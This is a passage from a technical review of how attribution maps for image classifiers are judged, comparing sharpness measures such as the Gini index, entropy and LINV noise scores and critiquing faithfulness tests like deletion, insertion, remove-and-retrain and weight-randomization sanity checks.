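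Maps with negative values cause another problem. If the attributions run from −1 to 1, the stretching moves zero to 0.5, so a map that is zero almost everywhere has a ratio of only about 2. Taking absolute values first avoids this.

**The Gini index.** Economists use this index to measure inequality of income. For a map with $N$ pixels, sorted from the smallest value $v_{(1)}$ to the largest $v_{(N)}$, it is

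$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2i - N - 1)\,v_{(i)}}{N\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_{(i)}}$$

The index is 0 if all pixels are equal and close to 1 if one pixel has all the attribution. For a map of ones and zeros, it equals one minus the share of bright pixels. The small square and the scattered map both score 0.94, because sorting the pixels by value discards their positions. The large square scores 0.44, so a clean map of a large object scores far below speckle.

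Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a real satellite image labeled "forest" and almost entirely covered by trees. A map that highlighted the whole forest scored 0.08, while one that highlighted only one small area scored 0.47. They considered the first map easy to read and the second misleading, and concluded that such measures are unreliable for classes that cover large areas.

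**Entropy.** Let $p_i$ be pixel $i$'s share of the total attribution. The entropy, divided by its largest possible value, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i$$

It is 0 if one pixel has all the attribution and 1 if every pixel has an equal share, so a lower value means a more concentrated map. Like the Gini index, it does not depend on where the pixels are. It also changes little with the size of the highlighted area. In a 224 × 224 map, an evenly bright object of 500 pixels scores 0.57 and one of 5,000 pixels scores 0.79.

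A related version, histogram entropy, uses the number of pixels at each of 256 gray levels to measure how varied the grays are. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change it either.

### Bringing position back in

A simple way to make entropy depend on position is to shrink the map first, keeping only the largest value in each block of pixels. If the blocks are 4×4 and the small square lines up with one of them, the square shrinks to one bright cell out of 16. If the scattered map has one bright pixel in every block, all 16 of its cells are bright. Both maps had an entropy of 0.5 before shrinking, but afterwards the small square's map has an entropy of 0 and the scattered map has an entropy of 1.

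Shrinking the maps affected their entropy in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, by Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026). They used brain scans to predict how CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, represents the photograph a person is viewing. They then mapped which parts of the photograph mattered to the match between the predicted and actual representations, for ordinary CLIP and for adversarially trained versions. At full resolution, entropy was similarly high for every version. On coarser maps, it fell for the adversarially trained versions but stayed about the same for ordinary CLIP.

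**JPEG compressibility** is the size of a map's JPEG file relative to the uncompressed map. JPEG stores an image as a sum of slowly and rapidly varying waves within small blocks. The rapid waves usually take up extra space, so a speckled map should make a larger file than a smooth one. A variant uses the error that compression introduces.

File size depends on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling a map's pixels usually increases it. But file size can't distinguish speckle from real detail. A map with a crisp outline may take more space than a blurred one, and a blank map takes the least. A single very bright pixel can also make the file smaller. If it is 100 times as bright as the next brightest pixel, converting the map to 256 gray levels puts all the other pixels in the bottom three or four levels.

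*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) uses two numbers, local entropy and boundary mass ratio, to describe the shape of a map. The aim is to find out which kind of annotation, such as an outline or a single point, suits which kind of map.

For local entropy, they divide the map into patches and compute the entropy of the active pixels in each, relative to the maximum for that number of pixels. Patches with fewer than two active pixels count as 0, and the score is the average over all patches. They interpret a low score as a coherent pattern and a high score as a scattered or noisy one.

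The formula does not always match this interpretation. A patch with the values 4, 4, 4, 4 scores 1, the maximum, while the more irregular 8, 1, 4, 3 scores 0.85. An evenly lit object therefore scores as noisier than random variation in the same place. Isolated pixels score 0 if no patch contains more than one.

The boundary mass ratio is the share of the attribution that lies on the edge of the active region. A solid 10×10 square has 36 of its 100 pixels on its edge and scores 0.36. If the 100 pixels are isolated, they are all edge pixels and the ratio is 1. The ratio separates a solid object from speckle, but a thin object or a clean outline also scores 1. The result also depends on which pixels count as active. If every nonzero pixel counts and an IG map has a small nonzero value everywhere, the active region is the whole image and its only edge is the image border.

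Karagoz and colleagues scored 15 attribution methods on these two scales. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's late layers, consistently gave compact regions. IG gave edge-like maps on some datasets and scattered ones on others. A method's score therefore depends on the dataset as well as the method.

The table gives the results for the three small maps. For local entropy, the patches are 4 by 4 pixels and the large square is in the center of the map.

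| Measure | Better if | Small square | Scattered pixels | Large square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total variation | Low | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Maximum over mean | High | 16 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Gini index | High | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Entropy | Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Local entropy | Low | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Boundary mass ratio | Low | 0.75 | 1 | 0.31 |

Only total variation and the boundary mass ratio rank both squares ahead of the speckle, and neither gives the two squares similar scores.

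### Estimating the noise directly

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu borrow two methods that engineers use to estimate the noise in photographs. They do this partly to save computation. Measuring the stability of IG on 100 images, with 50 perturbations each and 200 steps per map, takes a million passes through the network, while a noise estimate needs only one map per image.

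Both estimators produce a noise variance $\sigma^2$. The reported score is its negative logarithm, the log-inverse noise variance or LINV:

$$\mathrm{LINV} = -\log_{10}\sigma^2$$

A higher score means less noise, and one extra point means a tenth of the variance.

**LINV-C** slides a 3×3 filter over the map:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2 & 1\\ -2 & 4 & -2\\ 1 & -2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

At each position, it multiplies the nine pixels by the nine numbers and adds up the products. For a map with height $h$ and width $w$, the estimate is

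$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36\,(h-2)(w-2)}\sum(\text{response})^2$$

The 36 is the sum of the squares of the filter's entries. If the map is pure noise, with an independent value at every pixel, the average squared response is 36 times the noise variance, so dividing by 36 gives that variance.

The filter's weights cancel out over simple structures. At a vertical edge, for example, where each row of values under the filter is 0, 0, 1, the top row contributes 1, the middle row −2 and the bottom row 1, so the response is zero. The response is also zero over uniform areas, horizontal edges and steady ramps.

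The filter does not cancel out a single bright pixel. Each of the filter's nine entries multiplies the pixel once as the filter passes over it, so the squared responses add up to 36. In a checkerboard of ones and zeros, the response is 8 on every bright pixel and −8 on every dark one. The estimated variance is therefore 64/36, or about 1.8, which is about seven times the actual variance of the pixel values.

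LINV-C does better on the three small maps than any of the earlier measures. A solid square produces responses only at its corners, and the sum of the squared responses is 16 whatever the size of the square. Both solid squares therefore score 2.6. The scattered map has 16 isolated pixels, each adding 36 to that sum, and scores 1.1.

Other patterns can still distort the noise estimate. A diagonal edge is a staircase of pixels, so its responses do not cancel. Their squares add up to 20 for each row the edge crosses, so an edge that crosses 100 rows counts as much as 56 isolated bright pixels. Most real outlines are neither vertical nor horizontal, so a crisp outline usually adds to the estimated noise and a blurred one adds less. Vertical stripes one pixel wide give a noise of zero, although they do not show an object clearly. A blank map also has zero noise and so gets an infinitely good score.

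**LINV-P** estimates the noise from patterns that patches have in common:

1. Cut the map into patches that do not overlap, and write each patch as a list of pixel values.
2. Find the main directions in which the patches differ from one another, and the variance along each direction. These variances are the eigenvalues of the patches' covariance matrix.
3. Remove the largest eigenvalue and repeat until the mean of the remaining ones equals their median.
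4. Take that mean as the noise variance.

The method assumes that real structure varies in only a few directions, while noise varies equally in all of them. The structure therefore produces a few large eigenvalues, which pull the mean above the median until they are removed. For example, the eigenvalues 9, 4, 1.1, 1 and 0.9 have a mean of 3.2 and a median of 1.1. After removing 9 and 4, the mean and median are both 1, so the estimated noise variance is 1.

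The two estimators give very different results on a perfect checkerboard. Its patches all look alike or come in two versions, so they differ in at most one direction. LINV-P removes that direction and estimates no noise, while LINV-C estimates a great deal. On actual attribution maps, however, their average scores differed by less than half a point.

### Six methods on six networks

Myana and colleagues used these estimators to evaluate their own attribution method, entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG). It follows a path from a baseline to the image, as IG does, but divides the change in output differently. If the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$ at step $k$ and $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ there, then

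$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The weights at each step add up to 1 and are as even as possible while still putting a required amount on features with large gradients. The temperature $\tau$, set to 3, controls how even the weights are.

ERIG was compared with five other methods on three convolutional or mostly convolutional networks and three vision transformers. IDGI, the method most similar to ERIG, uses weights directly proportional to the squared gradient. Blur IG starts its path from a blurred copy of the image. Guided IG chooses its path to avoid large gradients.

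The table shows the results for ResNet-101. The two right-hand columns show the map's instability when each pixel value changes randomly by up to 0.1. The absolute change is the largest change in the map. The relative change is the proportional change in the map divided by the proportional change in the image.

| Method | LINV-C (higher is better) | Gini (higher) | Entropy (lower) | JPEG size (lower) | Absolute change (lower) | Relative change (lower) |
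|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 6.59 | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.40 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Blur IG | 6.65 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.39 | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG | 7.97 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.372 | 88.4 |
| IDGI | 9.43 | 0.83 | 0.891 | 0.28 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 0.60 | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 16.81 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.27 | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

The measures rank the methods very differently. SmoothGrad is the second cleanest by LINV-C but the worst by the Gini index and file size. IDGI has the highest Gini index here and on four of the other five networks. Myana and colleagues attribute this to a few extremely bright pixels in its maps, which raise the index even though the area around them is still noisy. ERIG's maps have a less noisy background and no such peaks.

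Some of the disagreement probably comes from how they prepared the maps. For entropy and file size, they summed the color channels and converted the result to grayscale. For the Gini index, they used a separate version made for display. An entropy of 0.998 means that all pixels have nearly equal values, which limits the Gini index to about 0.23 by Pinsker's inequality. The Gini index for IG is 0.70, so the two columns must come from different pictures.

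The likely reason is that a grayscale picture of a map with both positive and negative values shows zero as medium gray, so each background pixel gets a substantial share of the total. IDGI and ERIG produce mostly positive values, so their backgrounds are nearly black. Their lower entropy may therefore reflect a lack of negative values more than a lack of noise.

Myana and colleagues also tested whether LINV agrees with the stability measures. Their third stability measure is the absolute change in the map divided by the size of the change in the image. They ranked all 36 combinations of method and network by each measure and correlated the rankings, then repeated this without ERIG. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

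| Rankings compared | Absolute change | Absolute change per unit of image change | Relative change | Best of five concentration and compression measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINV-C, all methods | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| LINV-P, all methods | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| LINV-C, without ERIG | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| LINV-P, without ERIG | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

They conclude that LINV can be used as a proxy for stability. They also warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful or well-placed map, and recommend using LINV only alongside other tests.

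### How much of the agreement is scale?

Multiplying every value in a map by 0.1 doesn't change the displayed picture, but it divides the noise variance by 100, which raises LINV by 2, and divides the absolute change under perturbation by 10. LINV and the two absolute measures therefore improve whenever a method produces smaller numbers.

This could produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose three methods make maps that look identical but whose values are scaled by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. LINV would rank them in the same order as absolute change, with a correlation of 1, although a user would see no difference between them. The relative measure, which rescaling does not affect, would rate all three the same.

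Myana and colleagues acknowledge that LINV depends on scale, and say this is why it agrees less well with relative change. They describe stretching the maps to run from 0 to 1 for display and for a segmentation test, but don't mention doing so before computing LINV. The scores also suggest that they did not. ERIG scored between 17 and 21, which implies noise with a standard deviation of a few billionths or less. In a map stretched from 0 to 1, a single isolated pixel with a value of 1 would be enough to lower the score to about 4.7.

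The correlation with relative change is the fairer test because it removes the effect of scale. Without ERIG, it falls to about 0.2, so there is little evidence that LINV predicts stability among the other five methods.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of ERIG's lead comes from scale. All methods were tested with perturbations of the same size on the same images, so dividing a method's absolute change by its relative change gives a number proportional to the length of its maps. On ResNet-101, this number is 0.0227 for IG and 0.000081 for ERIG, so the IG maps are about 280 times as long. That difference alone accounts for 4.9 points of LINV, nearly half of ERIG's 10.2-point lead over IG. On the other networks, scale accounts for between a third and a half of the lead over IG. It accounts for only 15% to 23% of the lead over IDGI.

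Much of the rest may come from a uniform background. At a temperature of 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than one with a gradient of zero, and one with a gradient of 1 gets 40% more. If most gradients are small, ERIG gives every pixel nearly the same attribution, with a faint pattern on top. Stretching the map for display removes the uniform background and magnifies the pattern.

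Two results in the paper fit this explanation. In one experiment, Myana and colleagues gave each weight the sign of its gradient but left its size unchanged. On ResNet-101, this lowered LINV-C from 16.8 to 11.0, which means the noise became about 800 times as large. Changing signs can add that much noise only if the values were hundreds of times larger than the random differences between them. The original map was therefore either extremely smooth or almost uniform.

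File size helps to decide between these possibilities. If ERIG's map were extraordinarily smooth, it should compress much better than IDGI's, but on ResNet-101 the two methods' files were nearly the same size (0.27 and 0.28). Once stretched, ERIG's map seems to have about as much fine detail as IDGI's. Myana and colleagues take this similarity to mean that compression fails to detect noise. It could just as well mean that the displayed maps are about equally noisy and that LINV responds to something the display removes.

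An even background also makes a map seem more stable on the relative measure. Adding 5 to every pixel increases the map's length without changing the pattern it shows, so the same disturbance becomes a smaller fraction of that length. Dividing by the length corrects for differences in scale, but not for a constant added to every pixel.

Other experiments in the paper also show that LINV can be high even when a map lacks the qualities the score is supposed to indicate. LINV rose steadily with temperature, because a higher temperature makes the weights more even. It is highest at very high temperatures, where all pixels get the same attribution and the map shows nothing.

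Myana and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature along the path. On ResNet-101, this raised LINV-C from 16.8 to 19.8, but the maps changed about 700 times as much under perturbation (100 times in relative terms) and overlapped the object far less. Of the 12 baselines tried on the transformer EVA-02, the one with the highest LINV-C produced maps that overlapped the object least.

### Do people agree with any of these measures?

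Visual sharpness is an impression, so the natural way to test a measure of it is to compare it with people's judgments. Gomez and colleagues say that their ratio and the other measures they discuss still need this test. Myana and colleagues compared LINV with other computed measures, not with viewers' ratings. Goh and colleagues preferred numerical measures partly because, they argue, people are biased toward simple explanations, while a deep network may be complicated.

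Gomez and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use maps to predict what a network will answer. Researchers would rank the attribution methods by how accurate the predictions are and check which measure gives the same ranking. Gomez and colleagues expect the differences in accuracy to be small. In the studies they cite, maps only slightly improved people's understanding of a network or their trust in it. One study found that maps helped people slightly in predicting a network's output.

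That experiment would test whether maps are useful, not whether they look sharp. To test sharpness, researchers could show people two maps of the same photograph and ask in which the object stands out more clearly. With enough pairs, they could count how often each measure's ranking matches the choice of most viewers. All maps would need the same colors and treatment of extreme values.

### What a fair measure would need

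A fair measure of sharpness should be computed on the map as people see it, after the display's capping and stretching, so that multiplying the map by a constant or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Shuffling the pixels should worsen the score, and the object's size and angle should not affect it. A blank or heavily blurred map should score badly even though it has little noise, so the measure must also reward contrast between the object and its surroundings.

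The contrast-to-noise ratio, a standard measure in medical imaging, comes close:

$$\mathrm{CNR} = \frac{\text{average inside the object} - \text{average outside}}{\text{standard deviation outside}}$$

If the map averages 0.8 on the object and 0.2 on the background, and the background varies by 0.1, the ratio is 6. Dividing every value by 10 or adding 5 to every value leaves it at 6. Shuffling the pixels brings it close to zero. Heavy blurring usually lowers it, because it spreads the object's high values into the background. A uniform map has no contrast and no variation, so the ratio is 0/0 and a rule has to set the score to zero.

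This ratio becomes unreliable when the object leaves almost no background, as with the forest. It also averages over the whole object, so speckle inside the object barely changes it. The larger problem is that the formula requires an outline of the object, which has to come from the photograph or from a person who has marked it. The three small maps show why the map alone is not enough. The small square would look the same over an object or an empty patch of sky, but it is a sharp picture of an object only if the object is there.

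## Does a sharper map say more about the network?

An edge detector can turn a photograph of a bird into a crisp outline that looks like a good attribution map. But the outline contains no information about any network, because the computation doesn't involve one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats this warning from Adebayo and colleagues. Sharpness is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the network's output depends on.

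Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct map for a real network. Researchers test it indirectly, by altering the image, the training data or the network itself. The results of several of these tests depend on how compact or blurry a map is, which is a problem for comparing clean maps with speckled ones.

### Adding and removing pixels

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two tests that many later papers use. Deletion removes pixels, starting with those with the highest attribution, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. Insertion starts from an image without detail and adds pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

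Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.8 that depends entirely on one of four regions. If the map ranks that region first, the probability drops to zero after the first removal and the area is 0.1. If the map ranks it last, the area is 0.7.

The main weakness is that the altered images look nothing like the photographs the network learned from, so the network may react to the alteration itself. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore use a blurred canvas for insertion, which raises the scores of all methods. For deletion they use a constant color instead, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

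The two tests can also give opposite results as maps get sharper. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) computed maps on grids of different sizes for 1,000 ImageNet images. As the grid became finer and the maps sharper, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

The softmax information curve, which Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *XRAI*, is a variant of insertion:

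1. Blur the whole image.
2. Restore the pixels with the highest attribution to full sharpness and run the network on the result.
3. Divide the probability of the original class by its probability for the intact image.
4. Repeat with more pixels restored.

The vertical axis is the median of this ratio over many images. The horizontal axis is the amount of information in the partly restored image. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) explains that compressed file size roughly approximates this amount. A larger area under the curve is better.

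File size depends on how the restored pixels are arranged. Sharp pixels scattered over a blurred image compress poorly, so a speckled map probably reaches further along the horizontal axis than a compact map with the same number of pixels. That would lower its score even if the network does depend on scattered pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues also validated the curve partly by showing that its rankings agree with how the maps look, so the curve is weak independent evidence that better-looking maps are more faithful.

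### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much unfamiliar images can distort a deletion test. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information.

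Their test, remove-and-retrain, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which placed the informative features last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

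The standard methods did poorly on photographs. Removing the pixels that saliency maps or IG ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels, and no more than removing edges. SmoothGrad did even worse than a single map, for both gradients and IG. Squaring the gradients before averaging them worked much better, as did VarGrad, but Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

A drawback of retraining is that it tests new networks instead of the one that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original network uses. For example, if a network recognizes cars by their wheels, a faithful map highlights the wheels. But a new network trained on cars without wheels can learn to use the windows, so its accuracy barely falls and the map gets a bad score.

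The test also gives blurry maps better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about a network. With half the pixels gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle.

They then blurred finished attribution maps and ran the test again, on three datasets with nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring improved the score in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Yet a filter that uses only the map can't add information about the network, as they prove with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Among unblurred maps, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. An alternative test meant to correct some problems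 with retraining had the same bias.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a case of this. Its maps scored slightly below those of two smoother methods, but the difference disappeared after its maps were smoothed too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so the bias may also explain part of these two methods' success.

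### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a more basic test. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. For the linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. An edge detector's output would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the weights. A second test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

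Some of the sharpest maps fail the test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists as failures both guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at every ReLU, and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad passed, according to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025).

However, the result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. In a picture with a single object, the maps of trained and random networks may look alike because there is little besides the object to highlight.

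*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomizing a network's weights may also make its output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because it became more speckled, even if the original map reflected nothing the network had learned. Passing the sanity check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still rank the pixels badly.

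### Overlap with the object

Many papers compare the bright part of a map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. This measures whether the map agrees with the person. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may recognize cows by the grass around them, or a car partly by the road. If the network does use the road, a map that correctly highlights it would score lower than one that wrongly highlights only the car.

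*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* avoids this problem by controlling what the network can use. It arranges four images in a grid and connects each class score to only one of them. The other three cannot affect that score, so any attribution to them is wrong.

IG and the product of gradient and input produce noisy maps, but they were nearly perfect in this test because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. Grad-CAM's maps were cleaner but contained clear mistakes. When two of the four images belonged to the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted both, including the one that could not have affected the output. The test doesn't measure whether a map is right about the pixels inside the connected image, so a high score is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient.

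### How noise-trained networks scored

In their 2022 paper, Jha and colleagues measured the area under the softmax information curve for 1,000 random ImageNet images.

| Training | Map | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | Saliency | 0.510 |
| ResNet-50, no noise | IG | 0.544 |
| ResNet-50, no noise | IG with a noise tunnel | 0.590 |
| Plain internal noise | IG | 0.652 |
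| Shaped noise | IG | 0.683 |

Compared with IG on the ordinary network, the noise tunnel raised the area by about 8%, plain internal noise by 20% and shaped noise by about 26%. Most of the gain therefore came from training with noise, and shaping the noise added only 0.031 to the area. The table has one score per row and no measure of spread, so it is unclear whether that difference would recur if the networks were retrained.

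They also tested localization on 1,000 images with object boxes. At each brightness threshold, they computed the share of the object and the share of the background that the map highlighted, then took the area under the resulting curve. They describe the score for shaped noise as "slightly higher" than for the other networks but give no figures.

The information curve score depends on the network as well as the map. The first three rows describe one network and the last two describe others, so the curve is weaker evidence than it first seems that noise training makes maps more faithful. A network that tolerates blur well will recognize a partly restored image sooner, whichever pixels are restored first. Suppose two networks have identical maps, and the probability ratio rises steadily from 0 to 1. If one network needs 60% of the information to reach 1 and the other needs 30%, the areas under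 their curves are 0.70 and 0.85. Training with noise could plausibly make a network more tolerant of blur.

Dividing by the probability for the intact image is also a problem because it can give a lower ratio to a network that assigns the class a higher probability on both images. A network that goes from 0.5 on the intact image to 0.4 on a partly restored one has a ratio of 0.8, while a network that goes from 0.95 to 0.7 has a ratio of 0.74.

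*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports insertion scores that varied more across networks than across methods. The score of IG ranged from 0.17 to 0.64 across six networks, while the scores of six methods on ResNet-101 ranged from 0.18 to 0.49. Those six networks differ far more than a noise-trained ResNet-50 differs from an ordinary one, but the gap Jha and colleagues found is only 0.14.

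A simple and helpful control would be to run the same test on each network with pixels in random order, or in the order an edge detector gives, and report how far IG exceeds that score. If the noise-trained network also did better with pixels in random order, part of the gain would come from the network itself. Hooker and colleagues included both controls in their experiments, but the 2022 table has neither.

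### Cleaner maps with worse scores

Comparing methods on a single network avoids this problem. The table shows Myana and colleagues' results for ResNet-101, with methods ordered from most to least map noise by LINV-C score. Object overlap is the area that the map and the object's outline share, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over 19 brightness thresholds.

| Method | Object overlap (higher is better) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
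|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.078 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Blur IG | 0.064 | 0.310 | 0.430 |
| Guided IG | 0.045 | 0.381 | 0.577 |
| IDGI | 0.021 | 0.492 | 0.321 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.183 | 0.514 |
| ERIG | 0.162 | 0.489 | 0.327 |

SmoothGrad had less map noise than IG and overlapped the object better, but its insertion score was less than half as high and its deletion score was also worse. On each of the other five networks, SmoothGrad was ahead or behind on the same measures, though the gap in insertion was usually smaller. A user who chose between the two maps by eye, or by how well they matched the object's outline, would have picked the one that was worse at finding the pixels the network responded to.

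Less noise does not always mean a lower score, however. ERIG had by far the least noise, but its insertion and deletion scores were about the same as IDGI's. Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, so noise that doesn't change the order doesn't affect them. Overlap has little to do with these tests, since IDGI had the best insertion score and the worst overlap. IDGI's maps have a few extremely bright pixels, so at most thresholds hardly any others count as highlighted.

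The gap in scores between SmoothGrad and IG may not be due to averaging alone, because SmoothGrad here presumably averages plain gradients, which differ from IG in other ways. Comparing a method with its own averaged version is more direct, but the evidence from those comparisons conflicts. Averaging made IG worse in the retraining test but raised its information-curve score from 0.544 to 0.590 in the experiment by Jha and colleagues.

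SmoothGrad has repeatedly scored lower on faithfulness, but not in every comparison. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports a better insertion score on ImageNet for SmoothGrad (0.34) than for IG (0.27), although IG did slightly better on deletion (0.029 against 0.033). The insertion scores varied widely from image to image, with standard deviations of about 0.25. The benchmark filled the missing areas with black pixels, so its scores may also reflect how its networks handle black.

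### Stability and fidelity

Ye and Farnia studied the drawbacks of smoothing more systematically. To measure how much a map depends on which images are in the training set, they split ImageNet into two sets of 500,000 photographs, trained a ResNet-50 on each and compared the two networks' maps of the same test image. The table gives the average similarity with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, which used noise of 15% of the pixel range. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look.

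| Map | Structural similarity | Overlap of the 500 brightest pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.227 | 0.122 |
| IG | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| IG, smoothed | 0.326 | 0.163 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap of the brightest pixels, but the maps still had little in common. It usually also increased the overlap when the two networks had different architectures or training recipes.

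The cost is what they call fidelity, measured by the distance between the smoothed map and the original one. They prove an upper bound on this distance that grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$:

$$\text{fidelity error} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured distance rose steadily with the noise, while the difference between the two networks' maps shrank. Some of that shrinkage may come from smoothed maps having smaller values, but this doesn't affect the similarity scores in the table.

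"Fidelity" here means closeness to the unsmoothed map, not faithfulness to the network. If the unsmoothed map is a poor guide to which pixels matter, a map that differs from it could be better. For plain gradients, though, the unsmoothed map shows exactly how the network responds to tiny changes in the input, and the smoothed map shows exactly how a blurred version of the score responds to them.

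The gain in stability also has a drawback, because when two networks trained on different photographs give the same map, the map probably shows something about the subject matter but less about what distinguishes either network. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend different settings for different purposes. Someone looking for signs of disease that hold across many possible networks should prefer stability, while someone debugging a particular network's mistake should prefer fidelity.

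### Blurring the finished map

If the aim is only to make a map cleaner and better aligned with the object, blurring the map takes less computation than adding noise to the input or the network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* compared blurring with SmoothGrad, and blurring usually did better, even when SmoothGrad used its best noise level between 1% and 30%. The exception was the product of gradient and input on ResNet-18, probably because of that network's batch normalization. SmoothGrad used only 15 noisy copies per map, so random error may have worsened its results.

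Blurring an attribution map might reveal something real about the network. In a ReLU network, the product of gradient and input, summed over all pixels, equals the class score apart from the bias terms. The sum over a small region is then roughly that region's contribution, even if its individual pixels are an unreadable mix of positive and negative values. Kapishnikov and colleagues saw something similar in a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the class "cat", IG assigned both positive and negative values to pixels on each animal, but the total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

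This is consistent with the proof that blurring can't add information about the network, because the information was already in the speckled map and blurring made it easier to see. Blurring also removes information, especially about small details. The blurring filter that the study compared with SmoothGrad has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. Suppose a network relies on a watermark of 5 by 5 pixels with an attribution of 1, while an object of 100 by 100 pixels has an average attribution of 0.1. After blurring, the watermark's peak is about 0.004 and the center of the object is about 0.077. The brightest feature of the original map has practically disappeared, and the blurred map looks like good evidence that the network relies on the object.

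### The changed-network objection

Training with internal noise replaces the network that the user wanted to understand, so the new map cannot show why the original network made a decision. Suppose a hospital's classifier misread a scan because it relied on a label in the corner. Retraining with noise might produce a network that ignores the label and whose map is clean and centered on the lung. That map could be faithful to the new network, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of the original error.

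Jha and colleagues' goal largely answers this objection. They ask whether training can produce models that existing attribution methods explain better, rather than offering a new way to explain existing networks, and they suggest that their results could help people choose a model where explanations are critical. On this view, the hospital would replace its classifier with the noise-trained one and explain the new model instead. The objection still applies to networks already in use and to past decisions, and the replacement has to be accurate enough. In the spectrogram study, the switch lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points.

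The reply also changes what "better" has to mean. A saliency map is the exact gradient of its own network, whether that network is rough or smooth, so in the narrow sense neither map is more faithful than the other. But the gradient of a smoother network can describe its behavior over a wider range. Take the score $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(40x)$ at $x = 0$, and move the input by 0.1:

| Network | Gradient at 0 | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change |
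|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Trained with input noise, keeping 14% of the ripple | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

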